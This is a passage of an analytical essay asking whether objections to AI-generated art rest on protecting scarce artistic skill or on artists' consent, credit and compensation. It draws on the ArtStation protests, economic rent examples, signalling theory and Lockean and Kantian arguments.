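# Do objections to AI art rest on the scarcity of skill or on consent and respect?

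## The dispute and how its two explanations can be told apart

An image generator is a program that makes new pictures from a written request. Generators reached a wide public in 2022, when Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2 became available within a few months of each other. People who cannot draw can now produce finished illustrations in seconds, for a few dollars or for nothing. Many artists object to this, as do many people who have never sold a picture.

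There are two common explanations for why people object to AI art. The scarcity explanation is that objectors are defending the price and status that artistic skill commanded while few people had it. The consent explanation is that they object because companies built the generators from artists' work without permission, credit or pay. The two explanations differ most in what they predict about a generator whose makers first got permission from every artist and paid them. Doing so should remove most of the anger if the consent explanation is right, but almost none if the scarcity explanation is right, because a client can replace an illustrator with a licensed generator as easily as with an unlicensed one.

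### How a generator learns to imitate an artist

Training an image generator means adjusting its internal numbers, using a vast set of captioned pictures, until it can produce similar pictures. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) described how they built the best-known public collection of such pictures. They began with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted images that had alt-text, the short description that a page's author adds to a picture for screen readers and search engines. They took the alt-text as the caption and used an existing model, CLIP, to score how well each caption fitted its picture. They then discarded the weak matches, around 90% of some 50 billion images, which left 5.85 billion pairs.

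The published dataset consists of web addresses and captions, so anyone who trains on it has to download the pictures from the sites that host them. The procedure never involved asking the people who made the pictures. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using the dataset in its current form only for academic research. Their paper also notes that subsets of it had been used to train Stable Diffusion.

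Stable Diffusion learns to generate pictures by learning to remove noise from existing ones. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the model uses the noisy picture and its caption to estimate what noise to subtract to restore the original. After enough training, the model can start from pure noise and a new caption, then remove the noise step by step to produce a new picture.

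Captions often contain the artist's name, so the model comes to associate the name with whatever that artist's pictures have in common. *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models* (2022) reports that, in a trial of many names after the words "in the style of", the name alone could change the apparent medium, the palette and often the apparent race of the sitter.

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many of an artist's pictures a model must be trained on before it can imitate the style recognizably. Training many models on different numbers of pictures by the same artist would be ideal but far too expensive, so they used three existing versions of Stable Diffusion and compared artists who appear in the training data more or less often, in two sets of 400. For each artist they generated 1,000 images, measured how closely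 these resembled the artist's real work, and looked for the picture count at which the resemblance jumped. The threshold was 112 to 185 pictures for classical styles and 198 to 241 for modern ones. Van Gogh has about 213,000. The method assumes that the model learns equally from every picture, which Verma and colleagues concede is doubtful, but an art expert's ratings of 20 styles matched their threshold 95% of the time. An illustrator with a long-running online portfolio could easily have enough pictures in the data to reach the threshold.

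Users made heavy use of this. *Stylebreeder* (2024) counted artists' names in requests typed on the image-making site Artbreeder. Fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski's name appeared 521,464 times, and painter Tom Bagshaw's appeared 812,355 times. Most of the eighteen most frequent names belong to living artists who sell their work.

All this describes the early generators best. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) found that with two later models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, adding an artist's name often had little or no effect on the style. An objection only to imitation by name should be weaker against such models, but objections to training on artists' work without asking them, or to lost commissions, do not depend on names.

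### The protests of 2022 and the quarrel in 2026

The protests centred on ArtStation, a site where professional game and film artists keep their portfolios. Users of image generators had been adding "trending on Artstation" to their requests because the phrase steered a model towards the site's most popular images, according to The Decoder's *Artists fight "Trending on Artstation" by trending on Artstation*. In early December 2022, generated pictures began appearing on ArtStation's homepage. Artists responded with a stop sign reading "No To A.I. Images", which users uploaded thousands of times within a week, according to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*.

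ArtStation did not ban generated work. It offered a tag that forbade AI companies to train on a picture, but artists had to turn it on themselves (*NoAI Tagging on Projects*, 2022). The company's stated reason was that it did not want its site terms to stifle AI research and business that respected artists' choices and copyright law.

The protesters had different complaints. In *Unsweep the problem under the carpet, and fix it please*, vexod14 wrote that AI generation "isn't the issue itself" and objected to how companies had trained it and how people used it. In one short post, julianb complained about both missing consent and a flood of images that would drown out human work. Nanitchkov, the illustrator behind the "No AI" logo, called the output "soulless stealing" (quoted in PC Gamer's *ArtStation will allow artists to opt out of AI programs*), objecting both that it lacked soul and that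 it was stolen.

The artist Molly Crabapple made nearly every complaint in one Los Angeles Times op-ed, *Beware a world where artists are replaced by robots. It's starting now* (2022). She predicted that all but a tiny elite of illustrators would lose their work, called the training data "a massive theft", and said of art that "it is our heart". She wanted LAION-5B deleted and rebuilt from work that artists had volunteered. The op-ed doesn't make clear whether she would have accepted a generator built that way if it took the same jobs.

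Nearly four years later, the artists on ArtStation got much of what they had asked for. KitBash, a company that runs 3D art platforms, bought the site in August 2026. In September it applied the NoAI tag to all work, old and new, and began blocking known AI crawlers, as 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, described the reaction as somewhere between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late". The site still accepts generated pictures, and 80 Level thought this might remain controversial among artists who want them removed completely. If artists keep demanding their removal despite the new protection, that will be weak evidence against a pure consent explanation, because many of the generated pictures still come from models whose makers never asked anyone for permission.

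Similar disputes continue elsewhere. Comic-Con's art show used to let people exhibit AI work but not sell it. Complaints from artists then led to a full ban, described in 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*. Foley's *Artists and creators are leaving Etsy in droves* (November 2026) reported that many artists and creators were leaving Etsy over its new AI policy.

The courts have not settled the matter either. A class action that artists filed in January 2023 is now proceeding against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. The next major hearing is on September 29, 2027, and there is no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). In a separate case over about 104,000 car photographs, three of these companies argue that training is fair use, an exception in American copyright law, and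 that the outputs copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

### Scarcity, consent, credit and pay

A good or skill is scarce when less of it is available than people would use if it were free. Drawing skill was scarce because it takes years to acquire. Scarcity is artificial when a rule or custom maintains it even though someone could cheaply supply more. A marketplace that bans generated pictures creates artificial scarcity, and so does copyright. Most people accept some copyright, so calling a scarcity artificial is not by itself an objection to it.

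The usual slogan on the other side is "consent, credit and compensation". *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Monica Boṭa-Moisin, who coined it in 2017 to protect the cultural property of Indigenous peoples. Consent is permission the artist gives freely, knowing what it is for. Credit, or attribution, means naming the people whose work a new work draws on. Most countries treat it as a moral right of the author, but American law gives no general enforceable right to it. Compensation is payment, in money or otherwise, for the use of the artist's work.

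Creative workers who want consent and compensation do not always want credit. Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 creative workers (seven artists or designers, six writers and seven programmers). All of them wanted compensation for the use of their work in AI training, and almost all wanted to be asked, but several did not want credit. Some feared having their name attached to output they could not control.

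Some interviewees tied their consent to how threatening the technology was, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. One software engineer was fairly comfortable with training on his code while the tools were weak, but said that if they came to threaten his job prospects he would be "a lot more reluctant about giving that permission". Consent is a real condition for him, but fear of competition partly determines whether he grants it.

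### Why people object, and whether they are right

Both explanations are about what causes people to object, not whether the objection is justified. An illustrator who objects only because she is worried about her income may still be correct that a company had no right to use her portfolio. An artist may also sincerely feel wronged and be mistaken, if it turns out that learning from public pictures needs no permission. So finding out what motivates the protesters, whether fear for their income or a sincere sense of being wronged, would not settle whether they are right.

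The blog essay *Three arguments on AI Art* distinguishes an argument from artists' rights, an argument from lost livelihoods and an argument that the art is bad. It points out that a technology can destroy jobs without violating anyone's consent. Photography did great damage to portrait painting, and the essay does not conclude that photography was wrong. A company can also use someone's work without asking and without reducing their income. Since consent and competition can vary separately, sorting cases by both gives a test of what causes the hostility to AI art.

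### Four situations and what each explanation predicts

In this test, artists count as having agreed if the people whose work was used in training gave informed permission on terms they accepted. The output competes with artists if clients or viewers can choose it instead of the artists' work. The artists' loss may be in money or in standing.

The test must also include a third view, the process objection, which is that a work not made by a person lacks something of value, regardless of the training data or who loses income. Ackermann (2023), in *An AI takeover is not inevitable*, holds that creativity is how a culture constructs meaning and that machines cannot do this. Time's *How AI Will Make Art Worse* (2026) emphasizes that an AI has no life of its own to make art out of. This objection would remain even if artists gave permission and faced no competition, so it predicts hostility in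 every case.

| | The output competes with artists | The output does not compete with artists |
|---|---|---|
| The artists did not agree | Scarcity: strong objection. Consent: strong objection. Process: objection. | Scarcity: little objection. Consent: strong objection. Process: objection. |
| The artists agreed | Scarcity: strong objection. Consent: little objection. Process: objection. | Scarcity: little objection. Consent: little objection. Process: objection. |

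The 2022 protests belong in the top left cell, where a company trains a model on pictures without asking permission and sells the result to illustrators' clients. Every view predicts anger in that case, so no amount of it can show which view is right.

The top right and bottom left cells can distinguish the scarcity and consent explanations, because the two contradict each other there. The bottom left holds a licensed generator that takes commissions. The top right holds uses of artists' work that replace nobody. *Three arguments on AI Art* mentions image search and the recommendation systems of sites like Pinterest, which also learn from pictures without permission, and raises the question of why these should be acceptable if the issue is purely one of rights. A defender of the consent explanation could reply that few artists knew about the practice. The other natural reply, that recommendations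 bring artists an audience while generators displace them, partly concedes the scarcity explanation, because it appeals to consequences. Any hostility in the bottom right cell, such as towards a painter who trains a model on her own sketches and uses it only for studies, would have to come from the process objection or something else.

People can hold several of these objections together, so the question is how much each contributes. Comparing the two left-hand cells shows how much permission matters when competition stays the same, and comparing the two cells in a row shows how much competition matters. Hostility in the top left cell might exceed the sum of these two effects, because anger at having one's own work used to build one's replacement can arise only where the work is used without permission and the result competes with the artist. Crabapple connected the two when writing that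 the replacement of illustrators "could only be accomplished through a massive theft".

The table is also difficult to use for two reasons. First, it matters which artists agreed, because a licensed generator may have permission from everyone in its training data and still compete with far more artists who were never in it. Under the consent explanation, those outsiders have no grounds to object, while the scarcity explanation predicts that they will object as strongly as anyone. Second, the engineer's reluctance suggests that people may refuse permission when they feel threatened. If so, the artists who do agree to train a competitor will be an unusual group, perhaps better paid or less able to say no. One programmer whom Kyi and colleagues interviewed said that employees could not really refuse their company. Unlike cases from the market, an experiment can avoid this second problem by randomly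 choosing which people are told that the artists agreed and which are told that they did not.

The process objection and the scarcity objection are the hardest to tell apart. *Three arguments on AI Art* suggests that people admire technical skill partly because it seems scarce, and may be unimpressed by a generated picture because anyone could have made it. A viewer who says that such a picture has no soul could mean that there is no person behind it, or only that it was easy to make. Both objections would produce hostility in all four cells, so telling them apart requires varying the effort separately from the maker.

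## The argument that objections protect scarce skill

People who hold the scarcity explanation agree that image generators are taking away something artists gained from having a rare skill, but they disagree about what it was. Some say it was income and professional standing. Others say it was independence, since an artist who owns her tools and sells her own pictures needs no employer. Still others say it was admiration, because a good picture used to prove that its maker was talented. Each answer implies something different about who should object to AI art, and to what.

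### Status and artificial scarcity

Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, give the fullest economic version. Both belong to a British collective of academics and practitioners who work with AI. In an appendix to the book they argue roughly as follows:

1. Entering a creative career takes money and contacts. Beginners often have to accept unpaid internships in expensive cities, which people without family money cannot afford.
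2. These barriers keep down the number of people who can make and sell polished work, and the people already inside owe part of their income and prestige to that.
3. Generators remove most of the cost of technical execution, so outsiders can now compete.
4. Established artists have responded by calling generated work soulless and stolen, although many of them used to present themselves as enemies of gatekeeping.
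5. Their moral complaints therefore often "mask a desperate defence of professional status, hierarchical privilege, and artificial scarcity".

Most of their evidence is for the first step. They report that 13% of professionals in the British games industry come from working-class backgrounds, against about 37% if the industry matched the population. They also report that people from working-class families made up 16.4% of the creative workers born in the 1950s and 1960s but only 7.9% of those born in the 1990s, and they conclude that access has become much worse. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because if a smaller share of all workers now comes from working-class families, the working-class share of creative jobs would shrink even if those jobs had become no harder to get. The headline of a Guardian article in the paper's bibliography links the decline in the arts to a similar fall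 in wider society.

These figures don't show who objects to AI art. If objectors are defending privilege, artists from well-off families should object more than artists who entered the field without help. Comparing the two groups would test this directly. Artists without family money could easily turn out to object more, because they have more to lose when commissions disappear.

Illustration also fits the argument less well than film does. Before AI generators, outsiders needed a crew and a budget to film a crowd scene, but they could learn to draw one with paper and years of practice. Money made it easier to find time to practice, but a rich beginner still had to learn to draw.

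Woodbridge and O'Hare are more cautious in the appendix's preface than in its conclusion. In the preface, they say that unions and the artists who answered a British copyright consultation are mostly expressing legitimate interests, alongside self-protection. In the conclusion, they call the anti-AI movement a "reactionary manoeuvre by an entrenched elite". The evidence on class supports the preface better, since an artist can be privileged and also sincerely angry about how a company trained its model. Woodbridge and O'Hare answer the consent argument separately by comparing training with the way human artists learn, but even if that comparison refutes the objection, it doesn't show why artists raise it.

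### What an illustrator stands to lose

In an invented example of the economic version, a publisher pays an illustrator $900 for a book cover. Her best alternative work for the same hours would pay $400. Any fee above $400 would keep her drawing covers, so $500 of the $900 is economic rent, meaning payment above what it takes to keep a worker in the job.

Publishers then start using an image generator, and the illustrator must cut her price to $450 to win commissions. She carries on because that is still better than $400, but her economic rent has fallen to $50. A new law then makes the generator's owner pay a licence fee for the pictures used in training. The owner passes the cost on, so generated covers become more expensive and she can now charge $550.

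| | Price of a cover | Next-best work | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generators | $900 | $400 | $500 |
| Unlicensed generators | $450 | $400 | $50 |
| Generators that pay a licence fee | $550 | $400 | $150 |

The law is worth $100 a cover to the illustrator even if she receives none of the licence fee. An illustrator who cares only about her rent will support licensing for that reason, and so will one who cares only about consent, because the company now has to ask and pay. Support for licensing is therefore not evidence of which motive artists have, however many of them sign the petition.

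Other policies could separate the two motives. Suppose the government taxed generated covers and kept the money. The price of a cover would rise to $550 as before, but nobody would have asked the artists for anything. Alternatively, suppose the company asked each artist for permission and paid those who agreed a flat $300 a year. A flat payment does not depend on how many covers the generator makes, so it need not raise their price. If the illustrator draws ten covers a year, the tax is worth $1,000 to her and the permission scheme $300. She should prefer the tax if she is protecting her rent and the permission scheme if she is objecting to the lack of consent. (This assumes that she thinks $300 is a fair price for her pictures. If not, her choice of the tax would tell us less.)

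The example also shows which generated pictures an illustrator concerned about income has no reason to object to. As Econlib's *The Future of Art with AI* explains, people buy art for its most valuable uses first, so a fall in price mostly adds uses that were not worth paying for before, such as a cartoon of a bowling team. No artist loses a commission when someone generates that cartoon, because nobody would have paid for it. Woodbridge and O'Hare make the same point about a teacher who generates a picture for a presentation. If an artist objects to the teacher's picture as strongly as to a generated book cover, lost income is not the main reason.

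### Artists as small owners

Clarissou (2023), in *Artisanal Intelligence*, gives the scarcity explanation a Marxist form. In this account, a freelance illustrator is closer to a shopkeeper or village craftsman than to a wage worker, because she owns her tools and sells finished pictures, while a wage worker sells hours to an employer who owns the result. Large-scale industry tends to undercut small owners like her until they have to work for someone else. Marx and Engels thought that small owners in this position usually fight to keep what they have instead of joining the workers who have already lost it. Clarissou thinks artists are doing the same when they call for stronger copyright.

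Clarissou rejects the ideas that artists have a special kind of mind and that they have an unconditional right to control their pictures as property. Clarissou accepts a third complaint, that artists are losing clients and contracts, but disputes the proposed remedies. One campaign raised money to lobby alongside the Copyright Alliance, whose members include Disney, Netflix and Getty, and Clarissou points out that large companies use copyright against small artists, for instance by suing them over fan art. Clarissou also quotes the writer Alin Rautoiu, who warns against paying artists according to how often users type their names. A generator needs pictures by many people to imitate one famous illustrator well, but the famous illustrator would collect all the money.

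Clarissou's alternative is unions, which could bargain over pay, who keeps the rights to a picture and how employers use AI. Clarissou expects the big companies to take most of the gains while wages fall, whereas Woodbridge and O'Hare expect tiny independent studios to use AI to escape those companies. These writers have very different politics but suspect artists of the same motive. Neither work measures motives, so their agreement adds little evidence.

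Sarkar (2025), in *AI Could Have Written This*, makes a related argument about professional work. Sarkar uses the term "AI shaming" for several habits, including looking down on people for using AI, accusing them of it without proof, and insulting human work by comparing it to AI output. Sarkar attributes these habits to boundary work, the sociological term for how members of a profession separate themselves from people they regard as pretenders. In this account, AI lets people without an expensive education do work that used to require one, and those who have the education respond by making the use of AI shameful. This explanation fits a trained illustrator who sneers at people who type prompts, but it fits less well when the person objecting cannot draw, since the boundary keeps her out too.

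The property argument has a similar problem with employed artists. Someone who draws for a game studio usually gives up the rights to her pictures, so stronger copyright would not make her an owner. Yet Sarkar reports that when Boucher and colleagues interviewed early-career game developers, the strongest resistance to AI came from artists worried about copyright and art theft. When these artists discussed what AI would do to their work, they thought about the wider community of artists. Sarkar takes this as class solidarity, though it could also be ordinary concern for colleagues. Clarissou answers that employed artists learn to think of themselves as independent artists temporarily working for a wage. That may be true of some. But if artists defend property either because they own it or because they hope to, it is hard to see what an artist could do that would count against the theory.

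Clarissou also notices that artists, who insisted before AI generators that drawing was a hard-won skill, now tell people that anyone can pick up a pencil. Artists could still be protecting a scarce skill even though they invite everyone to practise it, because the invitation barely threatens professionals. As Clarissou says, a shaky pencil drawing is no use as an asset in a game or a film, so a beginner who takes the advice will not compete for the same work any time soon.

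### Skill as evidence of talent

Signalling might explain why people who have never sold a picture dislike AI art, which income and property do not explain. A costly signal is a display that is hard to produce without a certain trait, and is therefore believable evidence of that trait. Male bowerbirds, for example, build elaborate structures that they never live in. Only a fit bird can spare the effort, so a female can judge a male by what he builds.

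Simler and Hanson (2018), in *The Elephant in the Brain*, argue that art works partly as a display of its maker's qualities. Art takes time and energy to make and provides neither food nor safety, but every known society makes it. In their account, a fine carving or a difficult song is evidence of its maker's dexterity, intelligence and free time, which are worth knowing about in a possible mate or ally. If so, people should care how someone made a work as well as what it looks like. In Simler and Hanson's example, people shown a beautiful object will shrug if the artist found it on a beach, think it fairly cool if she 3D-printed it, and be amazed if she chiselled it out of marble.

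The philosopher Jimmy Alfonso Licon applies the theory to generators in an essay in Art Style's *AI and Future Creativity Politics* (2026). A photorealistic pencil portrait is evidence of years of practice, but the same portrait from a generator isn't evidence of anything about the person who asked for it. Once anyone can produce such pictures, skilled artists lose standing and viewers can no longer use the pictures to tell who is talented.

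Sarkar describes an incident that fits this argument well. A clothing company publicly accused one of its artists of using AI. The artist supplied evidence that he had made the work by hand, and the company apologised and paid him, adding that it was much happier to pay knowing that he was "legit". Only the company's belief about how he had made the pictures had changed, not the pictures themselves. But a company that opposed AI on moral grounds would have behaved the same way.

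Signalling explains disappointment with AI art better than it explains outrage. A pretty stone shows no skill, but nobody thinks that a person who picks one up has wronged sculptors. The theory does explain outrage when someone passes off a generated picture as handmade, because that person is faking evidence of skill. If signalling were the main cause of hostility, clearly labelling a picture as AI-generated should remove most of the anger, even though viewers would still think less of the picture.

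Objectors can be sincere even if this argument is right. Simler and Hanson argue that people are better at hiding selfish motives from others when they also hide them from themselves. An artist could be protecting her standing while believing that she is only objecting to theft. That makes it hard to test the theory by asking people why they object.

Simler and Hanson also report that people mostly vote for their group's interests rather than their own. This suggests a simpler explanation for the comics fan who cannot draw and hates AI art. She may be siding with the artists she admires, out of loyalty to people with a scarce skill rather than to protect a skill of her own.

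### The replica museum and the history of a work

Simler and Hanson ask readers to imagine a museum of perfect copies of the world's masterpieces. It would be cheap, and every town could have one. They think most people find the idea a bit silly, and conclude that people want more from art than the experience of looking at it.

That conclusion seems right, but the example barely supports the claim that people value art as evidence of the maker's skill. A perfect copy of the Mona Lisa shows as much of Leonardo's skill as the original does. Signalling can explain the preference for the original only if visitors go to see it to show off their own taste, which is a signal about them rather than Leonardo. Licon also discusses an even odder case, in which people offered either a perfect copy or the ashes of the destroyed original often choose the ashes, which show no skill.

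Simler and Hanson also say that replica museums don't exist, which is not quite true. Van de Ven's *Museum replicas* discusses the plaster casts and 3D prints that museums, particularly university museums, collect and display. In Slate's *Are Replicas Changing the Way We Experience Art?*, the writer walks through a replica of the Chauvet cave, whose prehistoric paintings the public cannot visit, and complains that the replica smells of tourists. People will go to see a copy when they can't see the original.

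Licon himself explains the ashes with what he calls thickness theory. On this view, who made a work, when and why are part of what the work is. A perfect copy of the Mona Lisa is a different object, because Leonardo did not paint it and it never spent years in his studio. He adds that as good-looking pictures become plentiful, each additional one is worth less to a viewer, while a work's history remains as scarce as ever because nobody can copy it.

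A generated picture also has a history, which includes the training pictures, the engineers' decisions and the user's request, but no single person's intentions account for the result. If thickness theory is right, the picture therefore lacks something that a viewer has good reason to want, and a viewer who values it less for this reason is not disguising a worry about status. This is a form of the process objection. *Synthetic Disenchantment* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, defends the similar view that valuing AI work less is human-centred but not mistaken.

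Sandis, another philosopher, argues that a work's aesthetic value can be separated from its origins, because the work is distinct from the process of making it. Its origins may still give it historical or personal value, but Sandis thinks the preference for originals is often a kind of fetish. Another explanation for this preference involves neither skill nor the nature of artworks. According to Apollo's *Digital replicas are not soulless*, the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer thinks that being close enough to touch a genuine old object makes people feel in contact with the past. That could explain the crowds around the Mona Lisa, but not much about digital illustration, where there is no original to stand near.

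Licon thinks the signalling and thickness accounts are both true. Signalling explains why people care so much about who made a work and how, and thickness explains why they would be right to care even if those facts signalled nothing. For example, a friend's clumsy sketch is poor evidence of talent, but its history matters to its owner, so a person who treasures it is responding to that history.

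Neither theory helps much with the illustrators who filled ArtStation with stop signs. Most publishers buy a cover for how it will look in a shop, and a generated picture can look right without any history. Thickness may protect a painter whose buyers want a painting by her in particular, but it gives much less protection to someone whose clients never learn her name.

### When scarcity is artificial

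Woodbridge and O'Hare use the word "artificial" for both the scarcity of drawing skill and the barriers to being paid for it. No rule made the skill scarce. Even if every internship had paid a wage and every publisher had ignored personal contacts, a beginner still could not have drawn a saleable cover. Unpaid internships and hiring through friends do limit who gets paid for drawing, and since custom maintains them, "artificial" is a fair description of these barriers. But generators do not remove them, because whoever commissions the work may still favour personal contacts.

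Rules that keep out generated pictures can now make the skill itself artificially scarce. Sarkar compares restrictions on AI to sumptuary laws, which reserved certain luxuries for people of high rank. Henry VIII, for example, banned anyone below a knight from wearing crimson or blue velvet. Such a law is useful only once merchants can afford the velvet. A marketplace ban on generated pictures works in a similar way, whatever the reasons for it. Labeling the pictures doesn't create the same scarcity, because they stay on sale and buyers who want handmade work can find it. If those buyers pay more for handmade work, the higher price comes from their preference rather than from a shortage the marketplace created.

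Licence fees are a harder case. In the book-cover example, a law raises the price of a cover from $450 to $550. The extra $100 can look artificial, but whether it is depends on whether artists had a right to refuse the use of their pictures for training, which is the point in dispute. If a bakery had been taking its flour without paying, a law that made it pay would raise the price of its bread. People would say that the old price had been too low, not that the law had made bread artificially scarce. Someone who calls the licensed price artificial has already assumed that the consent argument fails, and so can't use the label to refute it.

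### Training years and lost livelihoods

How much of the illustrator's $900 fee is rent depends on whether she has already trained. Suppose her years of training cost $60,000 in tuition and lost wages, and that she will draw 300 covers in her career. Ignoring interest, she needs $200 a cover to get her money back, on top of the $400 she could have earned in other work without the training. Before training, she would have needed to expect at least $600 a cover, so only $300 of the fee was more than it took to attract her. Once she has trained, she can't get the money back by quitting, so she will draw covers for anything over $400, and the whole $500 above that is rent.

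Economists call the $200 a quasi-rent because she would keep working without it, but would not have started if she had expected to lose it. At $450 a cover, or even at $550 with the licence fee, existing illustrators keep working, but nobody has a financial reason to become one. Publishers who are happy with generated covers may not care, but those who want a person to draw their covers will eventually find fewer people able to do it.

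Rent can also understate what an illustrator loses. Her next-best work might be greeting cards, and generators will lower the pay for those too. If greeting cards drop from $400 to $200 while covers still pay $450, her rent rises from $50 to $250, even though she earns the same amount and her alternatives are worse. Saying that objectors are "only" protecting their rent can therefore leave out a good deal of the harm.

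Woodbridge and O'Hare, Clarissou and Sarkar all accept that artists have legitimate worries about their work. These worries need not involve theft. When the price of a cover falls from $900 to $450 and the illustrator still draws it, the publisher gains the $450 that she loses, so society gains nothing from that cover. Society gains elsewhere, for instance from pictures that people could not afford before. The illustrator can reasonably ask why she should bear so much of the cost of other people's cheaper pictures. She could ask for retraining, temporary support or a union contract without claiming that anyone misused her work.

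The natural reply is that people in other trades also lose work to new technology, and customers don't owe them the old price. Clarissou agrees that artists deserve no exemption from what other workers put up with, but concludes that all workers should have more control over how employers use new machines. The reply works against a demand that only artists could make, such as a ban on generated pictures to keep illustrators' fees at $900, but not against a demand for help that any displaced worker could make. So an objection can come from the loss of a scarce skill's value and still be a fair moral objection.

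### Whether a hidden motive discredits an objection

Even if every objector were protecting income or status, their arguments could still be sound. Rejecting a claim just because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy.

Sarkar grants that the usual arguments behind AI shaming, including job losses and the use of copyrighted work, may well be true, even though they "cloak a deeper underlying motivation". Sarkar also worries that people will use the charge of classism to dismiss real problems, and notes that shaming may be the only way some people can answer powerful companies. Sarkar leaves open how to separate the fair criticism from the snobbery.

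If self-interest discredited an argument, it would discredit arguments on both sides. AI companies benefit from training on pictures for free. Woodbridge runs a studio of about fifty people that, by his own account in *Dream Machine*, uses every major AI platform the book discusses, so he has an interest in clients accepting AI-generated work. That is no reason to reject his argument that generators open creative work to people who were shut out of it, just as an illustrator's interest in her fees is no reason to reject her argument about consent.

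Motives matter when a claim rests on the speaker's word. An illustrator who says she would happily have given permission if the company had asked is predicting her own behaviour, and the fees she would have lost are a reason to doubt the prediction. Motives also affect which arguments people bring up. Simler and Hanson observe that people play up their most respectable reasons and leave out the others, so looking for what an interested party has not mentioned is useful. If thousands of artists agree that training is theft, their agreement is weaker evidence when all of them would lose money if training were allowed.

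One way to test whether an objection comes from principle is to see whether the objector follows the principle when it is inconvenient. An illustrator who says that nobody should use another person's pictures without permission should also ask before tracing a stranger's photograph for a commission. If she doesn't ask, she probably objects more to generators than to the use of pictures without permission. She could still be right that the company that built the generator should have asked to use her work.

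## The argument from consent and respect

An illustrator who asks permission before tracing a stranger's photograph probably doesn't ask before studying one to learn how light falls on a face, although she uses another person's picture in both cases. If she objects to AI training on principle, she needs to explain which uses require permission and why training is one of them.

### Training as theft of labour

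In *AI Art is Theft*, the philosopher Trystan Goetze (2024) considers what protesters could mean when they call training theft, and settles on theft of labour. One artist quoted in the paper compares AI developers to people who build robots that harvest a farmer's wheat without consent and deliver it to bakers. Goetze rules out a heist, because the artists still have their pictures. Plagiarism fits poorly, because generators only occasionally reproduce a training picture almost exactly. Imitating a living artist's style is common, but only particular users do it, so it wouldn't make every use of a generator theft.

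Goetze supports this with an argument from John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that people come to own things by working on them. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People own themselves, so they own their labour.
2. Someone who mixes her labour with materials she is free to use owns what she makes.
3. An artist makes a picture from materials that are free to everyone, such as ideas, techniques, stories and works in the public domain.
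4. She therefore owns the picture.
5. Nobody may use another person's property as an ingredient without permission, however much work he adds. A baker who steals grain has no right to the cake.
6. Developers took billions of pictures without permission and used them as ingredients.
7. Developers therefore stole the artists' labour.

Philosophers have long disputed the second step. Robert Nozick asked whether someone who pours her can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or merely loses her juice. Goetze sets this problem aside but answers the objection that creative work is too enjoyable to earn property. Goetze replies that much of it is hard and unpleasant, and that a farmer who loves farming still owns the crop. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that labour alone doesn't earn copyright, but Goetze's claim is about ethics and could be true even if the law rejects it.

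The bigger problem with the fifth step is that Locke's theory explains who owns a thing but not what ownership covers when the thing never runs out. A farmer can't sell grain that a baker has stolen, but an artist can still sell a picture after a model has trained on it. Owning grain mostly means being able to keep other people from using it up. Owning a picture must mean something else, and the two sides disagree about whether it includes a right to stop others from learning from the picture.

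The blog essay *why training ai cant be ip theft* (2025) argues that a right to show people a picture but forbid them to learn from it would be new, although rightsholders often talk as if they already had it. The law article *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes creating such a right, but only for AI training. This change to the law would need a justification, and *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) warns against two bad ones: that anything valuable must be somebody's property, and that copying without permission is wrong in itself.

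### Using a person merely as a means

Goetze's second argument applies even if the artist loses nothing. The different kinds of art theft all involve using something of hers without her consent, and Goetze argues that this is wrong because it disrespects her. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends, and a developer who takes pictures without asking seems to treat artists this way.

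Kant's rule is notoriously hard to state precisely. Pauline Kleingeld's *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* gives the clearest version for this purpose. On this account, I use you merely as a means if I use you to get something I want and don't, as a matter of principle, make this conditional on your actual consent to being used that way. A customer who would leave if a barista declined to serve him uses her to get coffee, but not merely as a means.

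Applied to image generators, the argument is that developers used artists to get something they wanted without making this conditional on the artists' consent, and so used them merely as means. The procedure that produced LAION-5B had no step for asking them. Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, describes the account as focused on the agent, the person who uses someone else. The test is therefore whether the developers would have stopped if the artists had said no, so it is no defence that most would have said yes. The argument doesn't depend on lost income, so an illustrator who never loses a commission has the same complaint as one who loses them all.

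The argument is weak where it assumes that using a picture means using the person who made it. Suppose someone crosses a snowy field by stepping in a stranger's footprints. He benefits from the stranger's effort without asking, and would carry on even if the stranger objected, but he wrongs nobody. A surgeon, by contrast, must ask, because the patient has a right not to be cut open and her consent waives it. Consent matters only where there is a right of this kind, so a defender of the argument from respect must also say what right artists have.

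A defender could say that a picture is more personal than a footprint. The artist Karla Ortiz, whom Goetze quotes, said of her scraped work that "it feels like my identity". But Kant's own theory of authors' rights doesn't obviously support her objection. In a 1785 essay, he argued that a pirate publisher wrongs an author by making him speak to the public without his consent, and training on a picture doesn't show it to anyone. *Following Generative AI Down the Rabbit Hole* (Mizrahi, 2024) treats authorship as a kind of dialogue and places the copying involved in AI development entirely outside copyright. Kant's theory would support a narrower objection, to making an artist appear to say what she never said.

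Kantians also disagree about what is wrong with using AI. Sticker (2026), in *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use*, applies the ban on using people merely as means to the treatment of workers, but adds that being a means for others is itself valuable. A displaced illustrator could then make two opposite complaints, that the company used her without asking and that nobody has any use for her now. Aylsworth and Castro (2026), in *Using AI, Using Humanity*, argue that people who hand their writing to a language model neglect a duty to develop their own abilities. A similar objection to generated pictures would apply even if developers had asked every artist for consent.

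### What Hollie Mengert could object to

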